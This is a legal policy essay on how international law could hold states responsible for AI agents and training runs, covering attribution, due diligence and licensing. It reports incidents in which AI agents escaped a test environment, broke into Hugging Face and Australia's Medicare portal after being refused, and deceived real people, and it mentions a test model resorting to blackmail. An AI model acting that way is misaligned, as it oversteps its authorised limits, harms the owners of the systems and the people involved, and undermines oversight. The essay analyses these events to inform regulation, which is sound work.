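Linking an agent to a company begins with finding out who was operating it, which security specialists also call attribution. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In one of Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, contributed to a test environment being connected to the internet by mistake. A court might have to decide whether Anthropic, Irregular or both were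 operating the agent. Domestic law would then determine whether an operator is responsible for an agent that went beyond its task.

Even if OpenAI accepts its agents' actions as its own, attributing them to the United States would also require a link between OpenAI and the government. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the US government instructed OpenAI to break into Hugging Face or controlled the test. The intrusion is therefore not an act of the United States under the 2001 articles, even though the agents reached Hugging Face's working systems over about four and a half days.

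The answer could differ if a government had commissioned the test. Suppose State A hired Company X to test whether its agents could break into a practice network, and one of them broke into a real company in State B. The Commission would ask whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. State B would have a stronger case if State A had asked for agents with open internet access than if it had ordered a sealed environment and an agent had escaped.

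In July 2026 a similar problem arose at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. The institute was testing how capable AI agents were at cyberattacks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the model provider's safeguards against cyber misuse. From 25 to 28 July an agent took actions online that the institute had not sanctioned, including attempts to deceive real people connected with an open-source software project. The institute's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Lowenstein Sandler points out that, unlike in OpenAI's case, no agent escaped from the test environment.

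Attribution is much easier here because there is no private company between the agent and the state. The institute is an organ of the United Kingdom and was operating the agent as part of its official work. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 4 applies directly when a state's own organ uses an autonomous system, because it applies whether a human or a machine performed the act. The institute's lack of approval would not help Britain much, since an organ's conduct counts as the state's even when it exceeds the organ's authority.

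*Treaty-Following AI* is more cautious. It proposes that states use agents designed to refuse actions that breach a chosen treaty, and it recommends an evolving interpretation of the Commission's articles that would attribute these agents' actions to the states deploying them. It also suggests that states clarify the matter. Some caution is justified, because Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities, and an agent is arguably none of these. But this may not often matter. The institute's staff started the agent, connected it to the internet and left it running, and those acts were the conduct of an organ. Britain could still argue that a particular action was too unforeseeable to count as part of what the staff did. I find this unconvincing, because the purpose of the test was to discover what the agents could do.

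State B would still have to identify an international obligation that Britain had breached. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agent had violated its terms of use, but a state's breach of contract does not by itself breach international law. The rule against intervention generally concerns coercion in matters that another state has a right to decide for itself, and deceiving a few software developers would hardly qualify. Some governments believe that unauthorised cyber operations can also violate a separate rule of sovereignty, a view Britain has rejected since 2018. A claimant state would also need to show some connection with its own territory, institutions or nationals.

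An AI treaty could create the missing obligation. If each party promised that its government bodies would not let agents interfere with outside systems or people during tests, the July incident would probably be a breach. If each party promised only to take reasonable precautions, the committee would have to weigh the institute's decision to allow internet access against its monitoring and quick response.

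### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States can agree to a broader rule than the Commission's default, as they did for space. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each party internationally responsible for its national activities in space, "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". Each party must also ensure that those activities comply with the treaty, and "the appropriate State Party" must authorise and continually supervise private activities.

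The article was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. They agreed to allow companies if states took responsibility for what those companies did there.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company's conduct in space counts as its state's own. On a broad interpretation, all of it does, so no one has to prove that the state instructed or controlled the company. On a narrower interpretation, the company's conduct remains private, and the state is responsible for authorising and supervising the company properly.

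In 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, posed some difficulty for both interpretations. Swarm wanted to launch four communications satellites, each about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, refused permission in December 2017 because it feared they were too small to track reliably and could endanger other spacecraft. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. That December it agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty and accept closer supervision by the FCC.

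The Swarm case resembles variant 1, except that Swarm defied a refusal, whereas Company X deceived its regulator. On the broad interpretation, the launch and operation of the satellites were activities of the United States, even though an American regulator had forbidden them. But attribution alone would not mean that the United States had breached the treaty. The treaty does not specifically ban small satellites, so to show a breach, another state would have to rely on a more general duty, such as the duty of due regard for other states' interests in space.

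It could also argue that the United States had itself breached Article VI, because a private activity took place without authorisation. The United States would answer that the article obliged it to *require* authorisation, and that it had done so by having a licensing system, refusing the licence and punishing the company. State A would have the same argument over whether "ensure" requires a result or only effort. No state appears to have brought a claim over the launch, so the Swarm case did not settle the point.

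### Should an AI treaty copy it?

The best reason to copy Article VI is that it would make proof much easier. State B would need to show only that the run took place and that State A was the state responsible for it. It would no longer need minutes of private meetings between Company X and State A's ministries, which it is unlikely to obtain. A government that knew it would answer for every large run would also have a strong reason to license and inspect its companies. The idea is already familiar to the most important host states, since the United States and China are both parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

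How much the clause would add depends on the rest of the treaty. If State A has accepted an obligation of result, Company X's run puts it in breach without any special rule of attribution. If State A has promised only to pass a licensing law, attributing the run to it doesn't show that the law was missing or inadequate. The clause would make the most difference to a promise about the state's own conduct, such as "no party shall train a model above 10^27 operations". An Article VI clause would make a private run a breach of that promise, which it would not be under the default rule.

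One objection is that space launches are easier to identify than AI activities. A launch needs a rocket and a launch site, and other states can often detect it, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once for customers in many countries. Large training runs are more like launches, because the data centres they need are hard to hide.

It may also be unclear which state should answer for a company's conduct. Swarm was an American company using an Indian rocket, and Article VI does not define "the appropriate State Party". An AI developer could have its headquarters in one country, rent a data centre in another and employ engineers in a third. A treaty would have to choose one of these states or make more than one responsible.

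States may be less willing to accept such a clause now than they were in 1967. Governments carried out nearly all space activity then, so a promise to answer for private companies added little to their obligations. Private companies already dominate frontier AI, and the United States and China would know exactly which companies they were accepting responsibility for.

The most serious objection to a broad clause, in my view, is the risk of escalation. If the clause attributed everything an AI company did to State A, an agent's unplanned intrusion into a ministry in State B would legally be an intrusion by State A. State B might then be entitled to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use in response to another state's wrong. The Commission's default rule avoids this by not attributing private misconduct to the state.

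A narrower clause would keep most of the benefit. It could apply only to training runs above the treaty's threshold and make the state where the data centre is located responsible for them. The ordinary rules would still cover an agent's unplanned actions, so if a private company's agent broke into a foreign system, the host state would be responsible for any failure of its own to take proper care.

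## Due diligence: what a state owes when the company acts on its own

If Company X acts on its own, State A answers only for its own lack of care. In the 2007 Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ explained that a state with a duty to prevent something must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed, and that whether it did enough depends on its situation at the time.

A compliance committee would need something more definite than that. Courts have supplied much of the detail since 1941, mostly in cases about pollution.

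### How the courts built the standard

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the ICJ traced the duty back to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide fumes from the smelter drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. The United States complained, and the two governments agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also told Canada to ensure that the smelter followed a set of emission controls. A government could therefore have obligations to its neighbour because of a private factory. The tribunal did not need to say how careful Canada should have been, since Canada had already agreed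 to pay for proven damage.

The Corfu Channel case added the element of knowledge. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it kept a close watch on the channel and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. Albania should have warned the ships, but it did nothing. The Court described every state's duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights, a duty that extends well beyond air pollution.

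The Court did not presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt, because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would have been. State B would be in much the same position with a data centre in State A.

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills that Finnish and Spanish companies planned to build on the river between the two countries. The ICJ held in 2010 that due diligence requires a government not only to pass suitable rules but also to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. If a project may do significant harm across a border, the government must first have the project's effects assessed. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the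 mills without properly informing Argentina, but it rejected the pollution claim because Argentina had not proved that Uruguay's supervision was careless. It also rejected Argentina's argument that precaution should shift the burden of proof to Uruguay, which is discouraging for any state in State B's position.

A year later the Seabed Disputes Chamber had to explain the "responsibility to ensure" that deep-sea miners follow the rules. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that it could not pay if the company caused serious damage. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber asked states only for best efforts, and its reason was sensible. It would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private company, but also unsatisfactory to let it rely on the rule that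 private conduct is not attributed to the state.

The Chamber also held that the due diligence standard can change as scientists learn more, so precautions that were once good enough may no longer be, and that riskier activities call for more care. Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than mining. A government could draw similar distinctions between a small model that sorts photographs and a frontier model that can write and run its own code. The Chamber added that a state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

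In May 2024 the full International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion on climate change, requested by a group of small island states, that explained in more detail what a state must do. A state must set up a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. The tribunal also said that risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm taken together.

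The ICJ adopted both points in its own climate opinion the next year, and also answered an objection that AI host states would certainly raise. Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions, because private conduct is not attributable to a state. The Court replied that attribution is not at issue, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, for instance if it has not passed the laws needed to limit private emissions. It described the standard of care for the climate as "stringent". *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises the result as a duty on states to do their utmost, under both treaties and customary law.

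Advisory opinions are not binding, although courts and governments take them seriously. In its climate opinion, the Court found that the Paris Agreement's committee cannot determine state responsibility, because it is meant to be non-punitive and cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. A similar committee for AI would need extra powers to rule that a state had committed an internationally wrongful act.

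### What a committee would check

Under these rulings, a committee needs to investigate what the state knew or should have known, what it could have done, how grave the risk was, and whether it had a relevant law and enforced it.

Knowledge would be the main issue in variant 1, where Company X deceived the regulator. Suppose the company declared a run of 8 × 10^26 operations, just below the treaty's threshold. Its data centre, at 10^21 operations a second, would finish that in just over nine days, but the real run took about five weeks. If State A collected weekly electricity readings from large data centres, its regulator would have seen the machines still running at full power in the third week, and should have asked why. The company might have replied that it was now serving customers, which also uses a lot of power. A careful regulator would then have asked for the computing logs. If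 Company X had forged them well enough to fool a competent inspector, State A would probably have met the standard.

State A would be in a weaker position if it had never collected the readings. The ICJ said in the United Nations text that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. A government shouldn't be able to protect itself by deliberately avoiding that information.

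A state's resources partly determine what it could have done to prevent harm. According to the ICJ, a state that lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. But in 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS applied the same general obligations to rich and poor sponsoring states, partly so that mining companies would not seek out the most lenient sponsor, although it accepted that precautionary duties could be stricter for developed countries. The difference between these approaches could matter for a small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre and has few staff in its technology ministry, but the United States and China could hardly claim to lack capacity.

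A government also has to use readily available technology. If a simple meter would reveal an illegal training run, a state that never installed one is hard to excuse. A state may still be responsible even if it shows that its efforts would have failed. The ICJ rejected that defence in the genocide case, partly because several states acting together might have prevented the genocide even if no single state could.

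The graver the risk, the more the other elements of due diligence require of a state. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a thousand. No court has adopted this calculation as a formula, but it shows why an unlikely disaster can justify expensive precautions. For AI, there is no agreement on the probability of disaster. The ICJ called the climate standard stringent because it considered the danger "indisputably established" by science, and State A would point out that no comparable consensus exists about frontier models.

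The last element is the easiest to investigate. State A fails it in Variant 2 because it had no law. A state would also fail it if nobody enforced its law, since the regulator needs staff, a right of entry and penalties large enough to deter a rich company.

A committee could also compare State A's conduct with what other governments consider good practice. The ICJ said the standards relevant to due diligence may come from non-binding texts as well as treaties. The Paris Call is one such non-binding text. If most host states came to require independent testing of frontier models, as the Call's signatories favour, a state that required none would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

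### Does the duty already cover AI?

A treaty could adopt these elements. Without such a treaty, State B would have to show that customary international law already obliges State A to supervise its AI companies.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by members of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers both malfunctions and misuse, and protects governments, companies and individuals abroad.

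The Corfu Channel rule is the best foundation for this claim because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. But it protects the rights of other states, so State B would have to say which of its rights the agent had infringed. The pollution cases are more specific about the care required, but they concern the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, cover only harm through physical consequences. State B could rely on Trail Smelter with some confidence if an AI agent disabled the safety systems of a chemical plant and poisonous gas blew over the border, but not if the agent copied a spreadsheet.

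Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. The United States told a UN group of experts in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation of due diligence. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that a specific rule for cyberspace exists. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts with information technology, but they called this a voluntary norm. Sceptics reasonably ask why governments would call the norm voluntary if they were already bound.

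One answer is that cyberspace needs no special rule, because servers stand on some state's territory and the Corfu Channel rule covers territory. This seems right, but it supports only a modest duty to act on what a government knows, which falls far short of a duty to inspect private laboratories for unknown dangers. The American position is also a serious practical obstacle, because so many frontier developers are American. That position is a little hard to reconcile with Trail Smelter, in which the United States complained about the fumes.

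*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further, arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It derives this duty from the precautionary principle combined with the right to life. The precautionary principle bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The right to life requires them to protect people from threats, including those from private companies.

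Human rights bodies offer several precedents on due diligence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, expects states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody has yet died. In a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. It expects governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, which is close to what a regulator of frontier AI would do. The Inter-American Court has said that a state can also be responsible for serious harm abroad that originates on its territory.

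Druzin and colleagues need the precautionary principle because scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. They acknowledge that the principle's legal status is disputed. Some scholars consider it customary law, while others would confine it to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general rule. The Seabed Chamber saw only "a trend" towards customary law in 2011, and in 2025 the ICJ treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules, without settling its status. A weaker version of the principle allows a government to regulate under uncertainty but does not oblige it to.

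Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, whereas the danger of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, who criticises strong precaution but favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair reply to the claim that governments should do nothing, but it does not settle how much they must do. Human rights law gives each state considerable freedom to choose its own measures.

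The right to life is also difficult to invoke against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The European Court's judgments bind neither. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not protect people outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but it is much harder to show that the European Court's detailed rules on rubbish tips have become customary too. Their argument is a persuasive reason for governments to assess and regulate catastrophic risks, but a case based on it would be hard to win against the United States or China today.

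A further objection concerns foreseeability. Just Security notes that states are usually responsible for harms they could foresee, and an AI agent may do something that surprises even its developer. Druzin and colleagues answer that people who build a system knowing they cannot predict its behaviour deserve more blame. Their argument about designers can be adapted to governments. A regulator doesn't need to predict the exact act, just as a fire inspector can see that a warehouse full of petrol needs sprinklers without knowing which cigarette will start a fire. It should be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, such as an agent with internet access breaking into a system that refused it entry.

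### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent did almost exactly that. It was researching public spending on health and seeking data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the portal repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent found other ways in, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to remarks by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in New York, reported by Common Dreams (2026). It does not appear to have reached personal medical records.

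OpenAI's models also targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the health department of the state of Victoria and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Common Dreams describes these as attempts. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* reports that the agent gained access to three other government systems.

The public did not hear of the Medicare intrusion for more than three months. Information Age gives most of the dates below. The identification of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face intrusion is included for comparison.

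| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies its models as responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion | 33 |
| About 11 August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 89 |
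| 24 September | Albanese makes the intrusion public | 98 |

If Australia claimed that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence on 18 June, it would first have to show that the intrusion infringed its rights. Australia could rely on the disputed rule of sovereignty in cyberspace and argue that the United States must take care to prevent private companies from entering foreign government servers. But the portal holds mostly aggregate figures for researchers, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident "relatively minor". It would be difficult to present the intrusion as the kind of serious injury that the Trail Smelter tribunal had in mind.

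Proving what the United States knew is an even bigger problem for Australia. Neither Information Age nor Common Dreams reports that American officials knew of the intrusion in June, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover it. Albania had lookouts above the Corfu Channel, whereas the United States, as far as is publicly known, had nobody watching this agent.

Australia could reply that American officials should have known about the danger, if not about the particular intrusion, because there had been earlier incidents. According to the research laboratory Transluce, OpenAI's models tried in May to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and into Data USA, a website of public statistics. They also hacked RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier in the year. But Common Dreams reports that OpenAI disclosed the RubyGems incident only in September, and Transluce's findings about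 May had not been public before then either. If the United States argued that it had received no warning, Australia could answer that this was its own fault, because a government can require companies to report such incidents.

Australia's reply has some force, since a state must actively look for information about risks. The general danger was also public knowledge. Just Security had already warned that agents act unpredictably and across borders, and Anthropic had reported that one of its models resorted to blackmail during a test. But a warning that agents may misbehave is much less specific than notice that a company's agents are breaking into websites. On the evidence so far, a claim based only on 18 June would probably fail.

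The United States had the means to require better precautions. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a developer can prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet, but this agent needed a connection to do its research online. Everett Lupton, a lawyer in Virginia, suggested more suitable controls to Live Science: limited access, detailed logs, human approval for sensitive actions and an automatic stop when something unusual happens. Repeated refusals by a government website could have triggered such a stop. None of these controls requires a scientific breakthrough, so the United States could not easily argue that precautions were unavailable.

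Legal rules might not have prevented the intrusion. Laura Ellis of the cybersecurity company Arctic Wolf told Information Age that legal liability would strengthen companies' incentives but would not stop agents from "going rogue", which she considers largely a design problem. Although this is a good reason not to expect too much of regulation, it is a weak defence for a state accused of failing to exercise due diligence, because the duty is to take reasonable precautions, whether or not they work.

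Once the Hugging Face disclosures came out in July, any government could foresee that OpenAI's agents might break into other systems, and could suspect that they already had. American officials could have asked OpenAI to search its records for other victims and notify those victims promptly. OpenAI began a review and found the Medicare intrusion around 11 August, but waited about thirty days before telling Australia.

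Australia has a stronger complaint about those thirty days than about the intrusion itself. Albania was at fault in the Corfu Channel because it failed to warn ships of a danger it knew about. If American officials had learned of the Medicare intrusion in August and kept quiet, the United States would be uncomfortably close to Albania's position, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did. Australia would therefore have to argue that, after Hugging Face, a careful government would have required OpenAI to notify foreign victims quickly. That argument is plausible, but the United States would have had only a few weeks to impose such a requirement, and due diligence does not require a legislature to act that quickly.

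Australia caused some of the later delay. OpenAI sent its message to a public mailbox that Services Australia checked once a day, according to Albanese, or hardly monitored, according to Information Age. The agency then took another five days to tell the Signals Directorate. A treaty that required states or companies to report incidents would also need to give them a properly monitored address.

Australian ministers directed their public criticism at OpenAI. Albanese complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the intrusion and the late notice, and a government taskforce is considering a response through law enforcement or legislation. Walsh said that Australia should prosecute the company. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that this would be very difficult, because an AI agent cannot legally form intent and prosecutors would have to prove what the company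 intended or knew. Both men were discussing the company's liability, not whether the United States had supervised it properly.

The United States would now find a similar incident harder to defend because it knows that an American company's agents have entered a foreign government's system and that simple controls exist. Yet the White House Accord is voluntary, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Voluntary promises can be part of a careful policy, but the courts have consistently expected governments to regulate dangerous private activities and check that companies obey. If another American agent caused serious damage abroad next year, the injured state would first point to the lack of binding rules.

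Australia would not have to wait for that, or accuse its ally of breaking the law in June. It has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory through cyberspace if it knows of the act and is able to stop it. A private company's intrusion may not fit that description exactly, but Australia could use the same reasoning to ask Washington for a rule requiring American developers to report such intrusions to the victim within days. Australia may require something similar of AI companies under its own planned standards.

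## Domestic licensing: how the state's duty reaches the company

If the United States agreed to the reporting rule that Australia might ask for, OpenAI would not have to obey the rule until it became American law. Treaties usually bind only the states that join them. The US Supreme Court made this point in 2014 in Bond v. United States. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, had put toxic chemicals on the doorknob, car and letterbox of her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Court noted that the convention itself creates obligations only for states, and that American courts could not enforce it without the statute. It then decided that the statute did not cover Bond's conduct.

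British courts take a similar view of treaties that Parliament has not written into law. Some countries, including the Netherlands, let courts apply clear treaty rules directly. But if a treaty names no regulator and sets no penalty, a court has little to apply to a company.

Decisions by a treaty's members may also be unenforceable in domestic courts. In 2006 an American environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed more production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, than the Montreal Protocol's parties had agreed. A federal appeals court held that the parties' decisions were international commitments, not law that it could enforce. Likewise, if an AI committee recommended that Company X delete its model, the company could ignore this until State A's regulator or courts ordered it to comply.

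Licensing is one way for State A to pass its duty on to the company. A licensing law forbids an activity without a permit, which comes with conditions, monitoring and penalties.

### Licensing a training run step by step

State A's law begins by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without a permit. The law should count later training of the same model towards this threshold. Otherwise, Company X could train a model with 6 × 10^26 operations, stop, and later add another 6 × 10^26 without either run crossing the threshold. California's law on frontier AI counts later training towards its own threshold of 10^26. State A could also forbid data centres to host unlicensed training runs. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal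 Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Company X then applies for a permit. It tells the regulator how large the run will be, where it will take place, which safety tests it plans and how it will protect the finished model from theft. The regulator can check some of this with arithmetic. Company X's data centre performs 10^21 operations a second, which takes about a million chips if each sustains 10^15, so a run of 2 × 10^27 operations would last about 23 days. If Company X has reserved the whole data centre for two months, the regulator should ask how it plans to use the other five weeks.

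The permit carries conditions. State A might cap the run at 2 × 10^27 operations and require a pause for safety tests after every 5 × 10^26, or roughly every six days. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving a million idle for a week costs about $336 million, although Company X could give them other work in the meantime. To keep pauses short, the regulator would need enough skilled staff to test quickly.

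During the run, Company X reports how many operations it has performed and whether anything has gone wrong. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to CSIS. In that time Company X's data centre could perform another 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so the permit should probably require the company to stop the run before writing the report.

Inspectors compare these reports with electricity meter readings, chip deliveries and computing logs. They need a legal right to enter the data centre without the company's consent. A treaty committee that could visit only by invitation would rely heavily on the inspectors' findings.

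Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. On the same assumption about chip prices, Company X's unlicensed run of 3 × 10^27 operations would cost about $1.7 billion in computing. California's law sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation, which equals the computing cost of half an hour of that run. State A might do better to set fines as a share of the computing cost and to prosecute managers who lie to the regulator.

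The last step is to revoke the permit. During a training run, this means ordering Company X to stop. After the run, revocation achieves little unless the permit also covers keeping and using the model, because Company X already has the trained model. State A's law should let the regulator order the company to lock the model away or delete it.

### How the United States divided its CFC limit

Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled chemicals, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. It does not require a licence to make them. The parties added the article in 1997, after smuggling had become a serious problem. Each party must tell the Secretariat when it has set up its licensing system, and the Secretariat sends the Implementation Committee a list of the parties that have reported. The committee can therefore spot a missing licensing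 system without waiting for a case of smuggling.

For production, each government decides how to meet its national limit. The United States gave named companies allowances. A company needed allowances for each kilogram it produced, and the EPA based them on what the company had produced in 1986. Four companies held the allowances for CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam and in cooling systems. In 1994 the Protocol allowed developed countries to produce a quarter of what they had made in 1986, apart from some extra production for developing countries. The EPA's regulations applied the same percentage to each company:

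| Company | Baseline for CFC-11 (tonnes) | Allowance for 1994 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 33,830 | 8,458 |
| Allied-Signal | 23,082 | 5,771 |
| Elf Atochem | 21,822 | 5,455 |
| LaRoche | 12,856 | 3,214 |
| Total | 91,590 | 22,898 |

The EPA did the same for the other CFCs under the national limit. Producers reported every quarter, and each kilogram over a company's allowance was a separate violation. Companies could trade allowances, but the seller gave up an extra 1 per cent of the amount it sold, so every trade slightly reduced the national total. The allowances fell to zero in 1996, except for a few essential uses.

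The method favoured existing producers, who received valuable rights for free. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover the windfall. AI companies that had already trained large models would have the same advantage if a government based training allowances on past use of computing power.

Tradable allowances would also be a poor fit for AI, and a permit for each training run makes more sense, because the total number of operations is a weak measure of danger. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever factory made it. Thirty training runs of 10^26 operations each use as much computing as Company X's single run, but they would probably produce thirty weaker models instead of one more capable model. If Company X could buy its competitors' allowances, it could concentrate them in the kind of run that the treaty was meant to control.

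The American system's constraint on the regulator is still worth copying. The national limit under the Protocol fixed the total number of allowances, so the EPA could not issue as many as companies wanted and still comply. An AI treaty could stop State A from licensing every run by setting minimum conditions for a permit, or a size above which no government may license a run.

### Permission before the risk begins

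The International Law Commission also favoured permits in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. Under Article 6, a state must require prior authorisation for any activity on its territory that carries a risk of significant harm to other states through its physical consequences. A major change to the activity needs a new permit, so a company with a permit for a run of 2 × 10^27 operations could not extend it to 3 × 10^27 without another. The rule also applies to activities that began before the state introduced it. If an operator breaks the permit's terms, the state must take appropriate action, which may include ending the permit.

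Under Article 8, if State A's assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, State A would have to notify the countries likely to be harmed, including State B, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding on the permit. Six months may be reasonable for a dam, but Company X's run takes five weeks, so an AI treaty would probably need a shorter period or a single consultation on a whole class of runs.

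These articles are a useful test of national laws because they require an official decision before the activity starts. If a law lets a company begin as soon as it has published a safety plan, the state has required information but has not authorised the activity. The articles are not a treaty, however, and would not cover much of what an AI agent might do.

### American law in December 2026

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). President Biden had ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 the Trump administration created a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to models before release. CSIS adds that the government's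 Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The federal government licenses exports of advanced AI chips, much as Article 4B requires for ozone-depleting chemicals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November the department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Yet an American company needs no federal licence to train a model on the same chips at home, so the United States has something like the Protocol's trade controls for AI but no equivalent of its production allowances.

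The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill this gap. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could leave it and continue training, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. If a treaty allowed "other appropriate measures", as the Council of Europe's convention does, the United States could cite the accord, but it could not plausibly call it a licensing system.

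Three large states have gone further than Congress. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety plan. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois also requires an outside audit, which the legislatures in California and New York considered and dropped, according to CSIS. None of the three laws requires developers to get an official's approval before training begins.

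Most of the leading proposals in Congress would let the government stop an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

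Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, under which the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. It could seek one only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

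If the government does nothing, a company that needs a permit has to wait, but a company subject only to a power to stop can go ahead. To use that power, officials must first discover the run and then prove that it is dangerous enough. In variant 1, Company X hid its run, so an emergency power to stop it would have been useless until someone discovered the deception.

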